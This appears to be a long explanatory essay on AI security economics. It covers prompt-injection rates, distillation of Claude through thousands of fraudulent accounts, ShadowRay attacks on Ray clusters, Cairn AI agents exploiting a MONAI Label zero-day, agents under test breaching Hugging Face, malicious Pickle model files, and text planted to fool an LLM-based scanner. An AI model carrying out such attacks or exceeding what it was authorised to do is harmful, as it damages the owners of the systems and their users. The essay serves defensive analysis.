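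The results for Opus 4.6 show why it is unsafe to put 3.77 percent into the formula, which would give a 98 percent chance of success after 100 tries. An average of 3.77 percent could come from a small weakness in every situation or from a few situations where the attack nearly always works, and repetition would have very different effects in the two cases. TechRepublic also points out that the percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product.

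Contests can produce more varied attempts than a script. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies, studied indirect prompt injection through a large public competition. Contestants can presumably change their approach when it fails, whereas the queries in the forecasting experiments could not be adapted in this way.

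### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Each ordinary answer from a model is worth a little to some attackers, so they don't need to break in. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also use distillation to copy a model's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them.

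In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks on its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges, over 16 million in total, went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

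That is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might well reach in ordinary work. The average is also misleading, because Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. A strict limit per account might have slowed Moonshot down while missing most of the other accounts.

Customers can get around such limits by opening more than one account. Someone who needs 16 million exchanges and faces a limit of 1,000 per account can open 16,000 accounts. If each account costs $1 to set up (another invented number), the limit adds $16,000 to the cost of copying the model. At $100 per account, it adds $1.6 million. How well a limit works therefore depends on how much it costs to open an account. Lowering the limit further would also block many honest users.

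Banning accounts has the same weakness. The companies bought access from resellers who, Anthropic says, replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

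Anthropic says it found the campaigns by comparing accounts. A single request for help from an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated activity and made it harder to open the types of account that the resellers exploited most, such as those for education and security research. Stricter checks on new accounts should help because they raise the price of each account.

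All of this is Anthropic's own account of its competitors, in a post that also argues for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The company says it identified the three laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, request records and, in some cases, reports from other firms, but it describes this evidence without publishing it. It claims that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on copying American models, but gives no measurement of how much the copied answers helped. The figures for accounts and exchanges are more believable because Anthropic can count the traffic on its own service.

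### AI agents and the cost of each target

Herley's explanation for why most people escape harm depends on attackers being scarce. Herley pointed out that even if there were two million cybercriminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them 1,000 to one, so most users could not each have a persistent attacker. But many copies of an AI agent can run at once. If agents can research a victim or adapt an attack to a particular server, some of the work that used to limit targeted attacks becomes cheap. In the invented table, a targeted attacker who spent $500 on each target needed $2,000 from each victim. If an agent did the same work equally well for $1, the attacker would need only $4 from each victim, the same amount as in the scripted attack.

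The best-documented case so far is of an attack that was still being prepared. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found a zero-day (a flaw that attackers can use before the maintainers know of it or have a fix) and that criminals had used AI to develop code to exploit it. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, a well-known criminal group planned to use it on a large scale for money. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. Google warned the supplier before the campaign began, and there is now a fix.

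Google's researchers inferred that AI had written the code because it contained a made-up severity score and more explanatory notes than human programmers usually write. They could not tell whether AI had also discovered the flaw. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told CyberScoop that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg", but this was his expectation, not a count of other cases.

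Writing attack code is mostly a fixed cost, so this case is evidence more about F than about c, the cost per target. A lower fixed cost makes smaller campaigns profitable. With victims worth $20 and the other numbers for the scripted attack unchanged, reducing F from $10,000 to $1,000 would reduce the number of targets needed to break even from about 111,000 to about 11,000, so a program with only 20,000 users would be worth attacking. Google was fairly confident that the group had used AI throughout its work, which might also have lowered the cost per target, but nobody could measure this because the campaign never reached its targets.

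In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents took part.

Cheaper attacks don't remove all the limits that Herley described. A criminal who gets into 5,000 machines still has to turn them into money, and an agent that writes good code may not help get a bank to release a transfer. But many AI servers offer something an attacker can use without going through a bank, such as computing power or paid access to a model.

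## What happens when software written for a trusted network reaches the open internet?

When someone puts a program built for a trusted network on the public internet, strangers can use it as easily as the laboratory could. Two cases with unusually complete public records are Ray, which distributes AI workloads across many computers, and MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images.

### Ray runs the code it receives

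Ray is free, open-source software that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The company Anyscale now develops it. A programmer who wants to train a model on fifty machines sends Python code to the group of machines, called a cluster, and Ray divides up the work and runs it.

Ray is designed to run other people's code. According to the *Security* page of its documentation, Ray makes no distinction between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and an S3 bucket is a folder in Amazon's cloud storage.) Anyone who can reach the cluster's job submission service or monitoring dashboard can run code on the cluster. The machines also exchange data in a variant of Pickle, a format that can run code when a program opens the data.

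Ray's maintainers rely on the network for protection, so they ask users to keep each cluster on a controlled, isolated network and run only code they trust. Ray doesn't separate users who share a cluster, so two groups that must not see each other's work need two clusters. The maintainers explicitly decided which attacks to leave out of this threat model. It suits a university group that controls who can reach its machines.

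### The disputed flaw and the ShadowRay campaigns

The public register of flaws lists Ray's missing check as CVE-2023-48022 but marks the entry as disputed. The maintainers object that Ray is not meant for use outside a "strictly-controlled network environment".

Attackers were using the gap by late 2023. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that their employer, the security company Oligo, disclosed the attacks in March 2024 and named the campaign ShadowRay. Oligo considers it the first known campaign against AI workloads. The intruders mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, stole passwords and other secrets, and copied data from AI systems in use. Ray's maintainers fixed some related problems and published advice on safe setup, but they did not change the behaviour itself, so users had no fixed version to install.

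In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found different attackers exploiting the same gap, possibly since September 2024. These attackers sent test requests, which needed no password, to addresses across the internet, and any server that carried one out reported back to them. Once inside a cluster, they used Ray's own scheduling to start their program on every machine in it, and the campaign then spread automatically to other exposed clusters. The Morris worm had spread in much the same way, through features that let trusted machines work together.

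The attackers looked for Nvidia's A100 processors, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. Mining probably earns a thief less than that, but the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. The attackers limited their use of the processors to about 60 percent so that owners would be slower to notice. They also shut down rival criminals' mining programs on the same machines.

Closing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. They distributed their software through the code-hosting site GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub took down their project on 17 November, they opened another the same day. Like the resellers who supplied accounts for copying Claude, they could replace an account with much less effort than it took anyone to find it.

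### Exposed servers and compromised servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet in November 2025, compared with a few thousand when Oligo first looked. Oligo found that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but gave no number. Later summaries sometimes wrongly present 230,000 as the number of servers that attackers had taken over. Some of the 230,000 were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers.

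The figure of 230,000 is only a rough count of exposed servers. The same post elsewhere gives "over 200,000", and a chart caption describes the growth as tenfold, although a rise from a few thousand to 230,000 would be much larger. The data come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Some of the added servers may be decoys set up by people who study attackers, since a well-publicised flaw attracts them. There is no count of Ray clusters on private networks, so the share of users who ignored the manual is unknown.

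Even if only 1 percent of the 230,000 were real, unprotected servers, an attacker could take over 2,300, many of them with several machines behind them.

### A login for Ray

Ray's developers announced a built-in login on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's post, though they must have started work on it earlier. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, a post on Anyscale's blog, Saglam (2025) acknowledges that anyone with network access to the dashboard had been able to interact with the cluster. Anyscale's paid services already had this kind of protection. The new login uses a token, a secret that all of a cluster's machines and users share, and Ray rejects any request without it.

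Sources disagree about whether the login is on by default, perhaps partly because of Saglam's post. It describes the token as initially "an opt-out", which would mean it was on unless a user turned it off. But the next sentence says the token will become the default in future releases, which implies it was off.

Whether Ray requires a login depends on the version. According to Ray's guide to token authentication, version 2.52 introduced tokens, but users have to turn them on. Version 2.59 turns them on by default when a script starts a new cluster on the programmer's own machine. If the programmer starts the cluster with a separate command instead, Ray uses a token if it finds one; otherwise, it starts without a login and records a warning. Version 2.61 turns tokens on by default for all clusters, including those that span many machines. In mid-November 2026, the guide advised users to distribute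 their tokens before upgrading to 2.61.

Large clusters come last because all their machines need the same token. On one computer, Ray can create a token and find it again automatically. In a cluster of fifty machines, a sudden change of default would stop the cluster from working until somebody had copied the token to every machine. But large clusters are also the most valuable to a thief, and owners who never upgrade won't get the new default at all.

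The token offers fairly basic protection. It never expires, Ray stores it in plain text, and anyone who can watch an unencrypted connection can copy it. The maintainers still tell users to isolate the network.

### The attack through a browser

A second flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, affected people who had kept their clusters off the internet. Suppose a programmer runs Ray on a laptop behind an office firewall. The firewall blocks requests from outside, but the programmer's browser is already inside. If the programmer opened a malicious web page, the page could make the browser send requests to Ray on the same laptop, and Ray would run the attacker's code. Ray had a check meant to reject requests from browsers, but it was too weak.

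The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52. CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, so there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it.

Attacks through a malicious web page also scale well. The attacker can wait for visitors, with almost no extra work for each one, and may reach machines that no internet scan would find. The ShadowRay attackers, by contrast, had to search the internet for clusters whose owners had exposed them.

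### MONAI Label and the Cairn agents

MONAI Label lets radiologists and researchers outline organs or tumours on medical scans with help from an AI model. *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026), an article by the security company Suriq, points out that a research group can start the server with a single command, often on a workstation or rented machine that the central IT department doesn't manage. Login is off by default. The project's introductory notes warn users not to put the server on the internet.

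Some users learn that the software has no login only when somebody tests for one. In *MONAILabel 3D Slicer*, a post on a forum for imaging software, a user named Daniel describes using the tool during an internship at a company. A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, showed that anyone with the server's network address could access the dataset. Daniel asks whether there is any way to add a password. The company was lucky that its own testers found the server, though one forum post can't show how common this problem is.

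In 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in how the server saved uploaded images. The server used a name supplied by the sender to decide where to save each file, and didn't check that the location was inside the image folder. A stranger could therefore write files anywhere on the machine that the server's account had permission to write. If the machine later ran one of those files, the stranger could execute arbitrary code on it.

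Amazon's security staff published their account of the attack on 20 November 2026. They learned of it because the attacker, like many research groups, had left a server on the public internet without a login. When they found the server on 10 September, it was running Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents to test the security of networks. They could read the operator's instructions and the history of what the agents had done (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*).

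The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses at universities in East Asia and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents worked out the steps themselves.

The agents' attempts on two other targets failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon Says Chinese-Nexus Hackers Used Cairn AI Agents* (2026), they spent about 16 hours on a database at one university and took 148 actions, including an attempt to use Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021 in widely used software. They also spent more than six hours on a university server with AI processors and other machines on its network. They collected about 80 real user names from staff directories, laboratory websites and academic papers, and tried more than 30,000 combinations of name and password.

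The agents did much better against a server running MONAI Label. They mapped which requests it accepted, found the upload feature and tested it. They went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*.

The agents gained root access, which means complete control of the machine, in a later session, not in those 11 minutes as some social media posts claimed. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software and Gained Root* (2026) notes that the result on another MONAI Label server would depend on how its owner runs it. If the server runs under an account with few permissions, an intruder who gets in this way also starts with few.

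The attacker may also have breached a second university. In another session, the operator gave the agents a connection into that university's network, which was running the same software. Greig writes that the attacker breached it with the same flaw, while The Hacker News says that Amazon believes this but has not confirmed it.

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, report or mention of it. It has only moderate confidence that the attacker had links to China. The instructions were in Simplified Chinese, the clock was set to China Standard Time, and the universities were likely to interest China. These clues are suggestive, but an attacker could easily fake the language and the clock setting. Amazon did not name a group or establish that a government was involved.

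The agents got into a server that had no login but failed to get into one protected by passwords. This suggests that logins help, but the comparison involves only two servers, which ran different software. The server without a login also had a programming mistake, and the agents could start looking for it immediately because they had no login to get past.

The case is also better evidence of how much effort each target takes than the AI-written attack code Google discovered in May, because this attack reached its targets. The operator supplied a list and a goal, and the agents did the slow work on each target, including reading academic papers to find user names. Amazon's account does not include the campaign's cost. A skilled human might also have found the flaw in MONAI Label quickly, but few criminals would once have thought such an obscure, specialised medical program worth the time to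 study.

### From the fix to the catalogue

Amazon reported the flaw to MONAI Label's maintainers, and a fixed version now exists. The following dates come from Suriq, except the CVE entry's date, which comes from Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October | Maintainers add the fix to the public source code |
| 18 November | Maintainers publish a security advisory |
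| 20 November | The CVE entry appears, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 |
| 22 November | Maintainers release version 0.8.6, the first with the fix |
| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue |
| 25 November | Maintainers release version 0.8.8, which fixes two more critical flaws |
| 26 November | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |

For 34 days, the fix was visible to anyone who read the source code but missing from the version that most people would install. The Hacker News correctly reported on 21 November that there was no fixed version, and one was released the next day. The previous release, 0.8.5, dated from 2024. Such a long gap would be expected of a project with few maintainers, but it could have other causes.

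Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) points out that CISA's three-day deadline binds only federal civilian agencies. Universities, which were the actual targets, don't have to meet it. Updating also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so the owner of an exposed server has to look for files that shouldn't be there.

### Other AI servers on the open internet

Software with a cautious default can still end up exposed to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, by default accepts requests only from that computer. Yet in January 2026 the research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. In most cases, the owner, or someone who packaged the software for the owner, had presumably changed a setting so that other computers could connect.

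That count covers 293 days of scanning. Machines connect, disconnect and change addresses, so the number exposed on any one day was probably lower. Like Oligo's figure for Ray, it measures how many servers strangers could reach, not how many they misused. Misuse can be as simple as running a model on someone else's open server while the owner pays for the computing.

CISA's catalogue is better evidence of actual attacks, but it doesn't record how many there were. In 2026 CISA added entries for LiteLLM, which passes requests to many different models, and GPUStack, which manages AI processors and runs models on them. Both concentrate valuable resources. A LiteLLM server, for example, usually holds the keys to its owner's accounts with several AI companies. However, a catalogue entry doesn't show that a missing login caused the attacks.

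Some commercial software, like some university projects, leaves access control to the network. Intel's *Security*, a page about the company's packaged software for running models, states that the server has no encryption or authentication, and that access control therefore "lives in the network in front of it". Intel makes the same assumption as Ray's maintainers but limits the damage if it is wrong. The software runs without administrator rights and contains no shell, the program that would let an intruder type commands. Ray can't be restricted nearly as much because it has to run its users' code, while a model server only has to respond to queries.

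### Is it a flaw if the manual warns against it?

Ray's maintainers have a better case than their critics sometimes allow. Ray exists to run the code that people send it, so a patch that stopped it from doing so would defeat its purpose. The maintainers also said where Ray was safe to use and who was responsible for keeping it there. If a program counted as flawed because it was unsafe when people ignored its instructions, almost any powerful tool would be flawed.

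They can also argue that the network is the right place for the protection. An organisation that runs twenty research programs can put one well-tested gate in front of them all instead of configuring and updating twenty separate logins. Ray's token shows the problem with separate logins, since it is a single shared secret that never expires and doesn't distinguish between users. Someone who relies on it and exposes the cluster may be worse off than someone who knows their cluster has no login.

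Lumelsky and Elbaz judge the design by how people actually use it. Users often put Ray on the internet despite the warning, and attackers have exploited the same weakness for about two years. The US National Vulnerability Database and Google's database of open-source flaws both list CVE-2023-48022, whatever the maintainers think of it. An organisation that searches its machines for known flaws can therefore find this one, but has no update that simply removes it. (Oligo sells protection for running software, so it benefits when people worry about Ray. The attacks are real all the same.)

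The warning also doesn't reach everyone who needs it. The person who exposes a cluster may have inherited it from a colleague who read the manual, without reading it themselves, and the people whose data the cluster holds have probably never heard of Ray. Telling users to be careful makes sense when they are the ones harmed by their mistakes, but when attackers steal data from a company's AI system, much of the harm may fall on its customers.

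Ray's maintainers could not have expected it to stay in the laboratory, because their documentation explains how to launch clusters on rented cloud machines. But the documentation also tells users to reach the dashboard through an encrypted connection, and anyone who followed every step would not have exposed it.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "flaw". CVE-2023-48022 is a flaw if the word includes intended behaviour that no longer suits the people who use the program, but not if it means only a failure to do what the designers intended. The broader definition is more useful for deciding what to do, because an intruder does the same damage either way. Anyscale's behaviour supports this view. Saglam describes the old approach as sufficient for trusted environments but "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments", and the developers have since been extending the login to more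 clusters instead of just repeating the warning.

The browser flaw, CVE-2025-62593, damages the maintainers' case more seriously because it harmed people who had followed their advice. Most programmers would think that a laptop behind a firewall counted as a controlled network. If browsing the web meant a machine wasn't isolated, nearly every programmer's laptop would be ruled out, yet Ray's documentation includes instructions for using it on such machines. The developers had also tried to block requests from browsers, so they knew about the danger. The flaw is therefore an ordinary implementation mistake, and they fixed it as one.

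The attack from a malicious page also weakens the argument that protection belongs in the network. A firewall sorts requests by where they come from, and this request came from the user's own computer. A token helps because the page doesn't normally know it. The token may be a poor replacement for an isolated network, but it protects against an attack that isolation doesn't stop.

MONAI Label's maintainers had also published a warning about internet exposure, but they did not use it to dismiss the report. That would have been hard to justify, because the flaw could also do harm on a server kept off the internet. Suriq notes that anyone with an annotator's account could exploit it even with the login turned on. If a hospital had kept the server off the internet and given every user a password, an attacker with one stolen password could still have written files outside the image folder.

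A documented assumption is a reasonable defence when the person who starts the server is likely to see it and following it is enough to stay safe. Ray's old warning was easy to miss because it was in a manual. Newer versions also log a warning when a cluster starts without requiring a login. A more prominent warning about networks would not have helped users exposed to the browser flaw.

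## Why can opening a shared model file run someone else's code?

The attackers who broke into Ray clusters and MONAI Label servers had to get a request to a running program. An attacker who shares a malicious model file doesn't need that access, because the victim downloads the file and opens it on their own machine, behind any firewall they have. Opening the file can be enough to run the attacker's code because pickle, for years the usual format for sharing models, stores instructions as well as data, and Python has to follow those instructions to load the model.

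### How Pickle rebuilds an object

A running program holds a model in memory as connected objects, such as layers, settings and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Serialization turns those objects into a sequence of bytes that a program can save or send, and deserialization turns the bytes back into objects.

Some file formats, such as the common text format JSON, hold only data. A JSON file can contain numbers, text, lists and a few other basic types, and a program that reads the file gets those values back. Pickle can save almost any Python object, including types that researchers define themselves. No fixed list of types could cover all of these, so a Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding each object. For a custom type, the instructions name a function that can rebuild the object and include the inputs it needs.

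To load the file, Python works through the recipe in order. It creates the simple values, finds each named function in the software on the machine, calls it with the inputs from the file, and adds the result to the object it is building. According to the format's manual page, Python's *pickle*, the file holds the function's name but not its code. The designers deliberately left out the code for custom types too, so that a programmer can fix a bug in a type's code and still load old files.

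Whoever writes a Pickle file chooses which functions Python calls when loading it. Every Python installation includes functions that can delete files or start other programs. If the file names one of them, Python calls it just as it would call a function that builds a layer. The attacker doesn't need to find a programming mistake, because Pickle is working as designed. The code runs during loading, before the user has asked the model to do anything, and the model may work normally afterwards.

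### From colleagues to public hubs

Pickle suits a research group. A researcher can save a half-finished experiment with one line of code, and a colleague can open it and continue the work. Opening the file adds little risk, since anyone in the group who wanted to run malicious code on the shared machines could probably do so anyway. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the risk as acceptable when machine learning "was still budding".

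The 2009 manual for Python 3.1 already warned users never to open Pickle data from "an untrusted or unauthenticated source". PyTorch's developers nevertheless built its standard functions for saving and loading models on Pickle. PyTorch's security policy states that models are programs and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The policy doesn't count the resulting harm as a vulnerability in PyTorch, much as Ray's maintainers don't accept responsibility for exposed clusters.

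Model files from inside an organisation can be unsafe too. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki mentions an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who attacked large training runs partly by hiding malicious code in saved models.

On a public hub, most users know nothing about the person who uploaded a model. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). An attacker has to upload a file only once, and each further download requires no more work from the attacker.

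Estimates of how many files are malicious vary widely. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, a study from the Politecnico di Milano, cites a three-month search of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models. It also cites Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face and had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The larger figures count warnings, many of which are false alarms.

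### How common is Pickle now?

Two recent counts of how many popular models still use Pickle seem inconsistent. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (a repository is a model's page and files) that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, and found Pickle files in 44.9 percent. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same threshold to 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found Pickle in 9.3 percent.

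The main reason for the difference is that the 44.9 percent covers everything popular on the hub at one time, including models that people had uploaded years earlier, while the 9.3 percent covers only new arrivals. Most people who publish a popular model today avoid Pickle, but the old files are still there. If all the older repositories had stayed popular and kept their Pickle files, the two groups together would contain Pickle in just under a third of cases. (This is a crude estimate, which leaves out models uploaded in the months between the two counts.)

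The studies also identified file formats differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, which can be misleading. Qin and colleagues also started with extensions, but then tested the files for which Hugging Face had no scan result. Only 580 of the 10,125 files they suspected of needing Pickle turned out not to need it, so wrong guesses based on extensions probably explain little of the gap.

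Monthly downloads from repositories that contained Pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. The increase may mostly reflect the growth of the hub, since the number of popular repositories in the study grew sevenfold over roughly the same period. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads came from repositories that also offered a safer format, and the figures don't show which file people downloaded. Repositories with only Pickle still had more than 400 million downloads a month, and they included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

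### Files that hold only numbers

The simplest defence is a file format that cannot store instructions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a short JSON description of the model's arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It cannot name a function for the loading program to call. The format is also fast, because a program can read some of the weights without loading the whole file.

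A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code that defines its layers and how they fit together, which the user also needs to run the model. For a common type of model, this code is part of a well-known library that the user has already installed. If the model is unusual, the user may have to get the code in a separate file from the person who uploaded the weights, and is then trusting a stranger's code again.

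Hugging Face announced in April 2026 that safetensors had become the hub's default format and that the PyTorch Foundation would host the project. The safetensors developers are working with the PyTorch developers to make the format available within PyTorch.

Owners of older models have been slower to switch to safetensors. Hugging Face runs a tool that anyone can use to convert any public model to the format and offer the new file to its owner. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined about 43,600 of these offers and found that developers had ignored most of them. Some owners had probably abandoned their models, and others may have been wary of a file they hadn't asked for. Developers who adopted the format sometimes had trouble loading the converted model or found that it performed worse.

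Accepting an offer adds a file but doesn't remove the old one, so the repository may still contain a Pickle file. A model first released in safetensors can also gain a Pickle file later. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their weights in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found versions that other people had trained further and published with an extra Pickle file recording the training settings.

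### Restricted loading

Restricted loading keeps Pickle but limits which functions a file can call. PyTorch's restricted loader allows only a short list of functions that ordinary weights need, and it rejects any file that uses other functions. It was optional until version 2.6, when PyTorch's developers made it the default, after warning users about the change since version 2.4. In the 2.6 release notes, the developers call this an important security improvement but acknowledge that it breaks compatibility with older code.

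To find out how much PyTorch's list of allowed functions would break, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only Pickle files and were able to analyse 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4 percent), at least one model needed a function that wasn't on the list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. That share may be different for less popular models, which the sample left out.

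A user whose model won't load can add functions to the list of allowed ones, but has to work out which are safe. The user can also turn off the protection, and some libraries do this automatically. Flair, a library for analysing text, disables restricted loading because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't allow. One of its models, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's page for the model warns of suspicious contents, although Kellas and colleagues checked the model and the library's source code by hand and found nothing wrong. Few users would do such a check, so most have to ignore the warning or do without the model.

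The restricted loader has had flaws too. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with restricted loading turned on. Version 2.6 fixed this and also changed the default, so users who had turned on restricted loading before then were less safe than they thought. Debian, which includes PyTorch in its version of Linux, describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, that could let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. Version 2.10 fixed it. Both flaws were implementation mistakes in a sound design, and updating PyTorch fixes them.

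### Scanners

A scanner examines a model file and reports anything suspicious, but the user decides whether to open the file. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. Most scanners compare the functions named in a file with lists of dangerous or harmless ones. They miss some attacks because nobody can list every function that might do harm. They also raise false alarms because a function that an attacker could misuse may have a legitimate use in another model.

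Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners with PyTorch's restricted loader and their own loader, PickleBall, testing all four on the same 84 malicious files and 252 benign models.

| Defence | Type | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Benign models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's default | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
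| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 |

The two loaders stopped every attack but also blocked many good models. The scanners blocked fewer good models but missed some attacks. ModelTracer missed many malicious files because it looks for only a few kinds of behaviour.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raises many more false alarms. When Qin and colleagues tried it on 706 benign models, it flagged 177, about a quarter. The sample was unusual because 685 of the files had no Hugging Face scan result and Hugging Face had labelled the other 21 "unsafe". But the false alarm rate among the 685 was still about 23 percent.

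Only 21 of the 8,859 Pickle files scanned from popular new repositories were labelled "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images, and they used a general-purpose Python function for an innocent reason. Another 2,998 files, about a third of the total, were labelled "caution".

False alarms matter a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious (an invented figure), and a scanner always catches it but also flags a quarter of benign files. For every 1,000 files, users would see one correct warning and about 250 false ones. Anyone who investigated the first twenty warnings and found nothing would probably ignore the rest. If the scanner flagged only 0.7 percent of benign files, users would see about seven false warnings for each correct one, few enough for a careful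 user to check.

### PickleBall and DITTO

PickleBall is designed to block fewer harmless models than PyTorch's loader without letting in more attacks. The PickleBall paper argues that a single list of permitted functions will always be too short for some libraries, and that adding every library's functions would give attackers more functions to exploit. PickleBall therefore makes a separate list for each type of model. It analyzes the source code of the model's library to work out what objects such a model should contain, and permits only the functions needed to rebuild them.

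When someone loads a file, PickleBall blocks any call to a function that isn't on the list. If the file only refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Many models contain leftover training records that nobody needs, and the placeholders let these models load. Making a list takes about 14 seconds, and a developer has to do it only when the library changes. The checks add roughly 2 percent to loading time.

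PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 benign models (79.8 percent), compared with 157 for PyTorch's default loader. The benefit depends heavily on which library a model comes from. All 95 models that PyTorch rejected came from four of the 16 libraries. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models but only 15 of the 51 from the latest version of YOLO. PyTorch's loader worked on every model from the other 12 libraries, while PickleBall failed on two. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

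Blocking all 84 malicious files is a good result, but existing scanners had found 82 of them, so they mostly represent known attacks. Qin and colleagues later concluded that one of the 84 was harmless. Even if the other 83 were a random sample of attacks, a defence that missed 3.5 percent of attacks would have a 5 percent chance of blocking all 83. Attackers would also adapt to the defence. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine permitted functions to do harm, though they knew of no case.

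Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that takes into account what a function is for. It opens the file with the user's own machine learning software, so that it examines the same contents that would load. It then simulates the recipe without carrying out any risky step, and records what each step would have done. Removing the routine steps shortens this record by almost 90 percent on average. A language model then classifies the remaining functions as either rebuilding a model or doing something else.

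Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. It caught every malicious file in each of three runs and wrongly flagged about seven benign ones per run, or 0.7 percent. Existing scanners did much worse, though some of the test files came from the researchers' own study of where those scanners fail, which put the scanners at a disadvantage. DITTO took about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the others. The delay is small for one user but would add up for a hub with millions of models.

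The results also depend on which language model judges the files. The figures above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and rather old model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most likely because those files were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms the researchers examined, DeepSeek described harmless behaviour but still gave a verdict of "likely malicious".

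Attackers could also put text in a file to persuade the language model that the file is harmless. DITTO still caught the attack when Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

### When "safe" loading ran code

Some developers have tried to make loading safe while keeping the convenience of storing a complete model in one file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* examines two of these efforts, Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for saving models made with the toolkit scikit-learn. The paper reports six new flaws, three in each, all of which let a malicious file run code as it loaded. Developers have since fixed all six.

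Keras and Skops describe a model's structure in JSON, which can't run code by itself. But the JSON contains the names of Python functions and types, which the loading program looks up and uses. The file therefore influences what Python runs, as a Pickle file does, and safety depends on how strictly the program checks each name. The flaws were gaps in those checks or cases where the program skipped them. Safetensors is safer because it can express so little, not because it uses JSON.

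Google's security staff, who handle vulnerability reports for Keras, changed their minds about safe mode during the study. They declined to fix the last of the three Keras flaws, which involved older files, and told the researchers that they "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". Keras's developers then fixed the flaw. The two responses are compatible because safe mode blocks some attacks and is worth leaving on, but it is not enough reason to trust a stranger's file.

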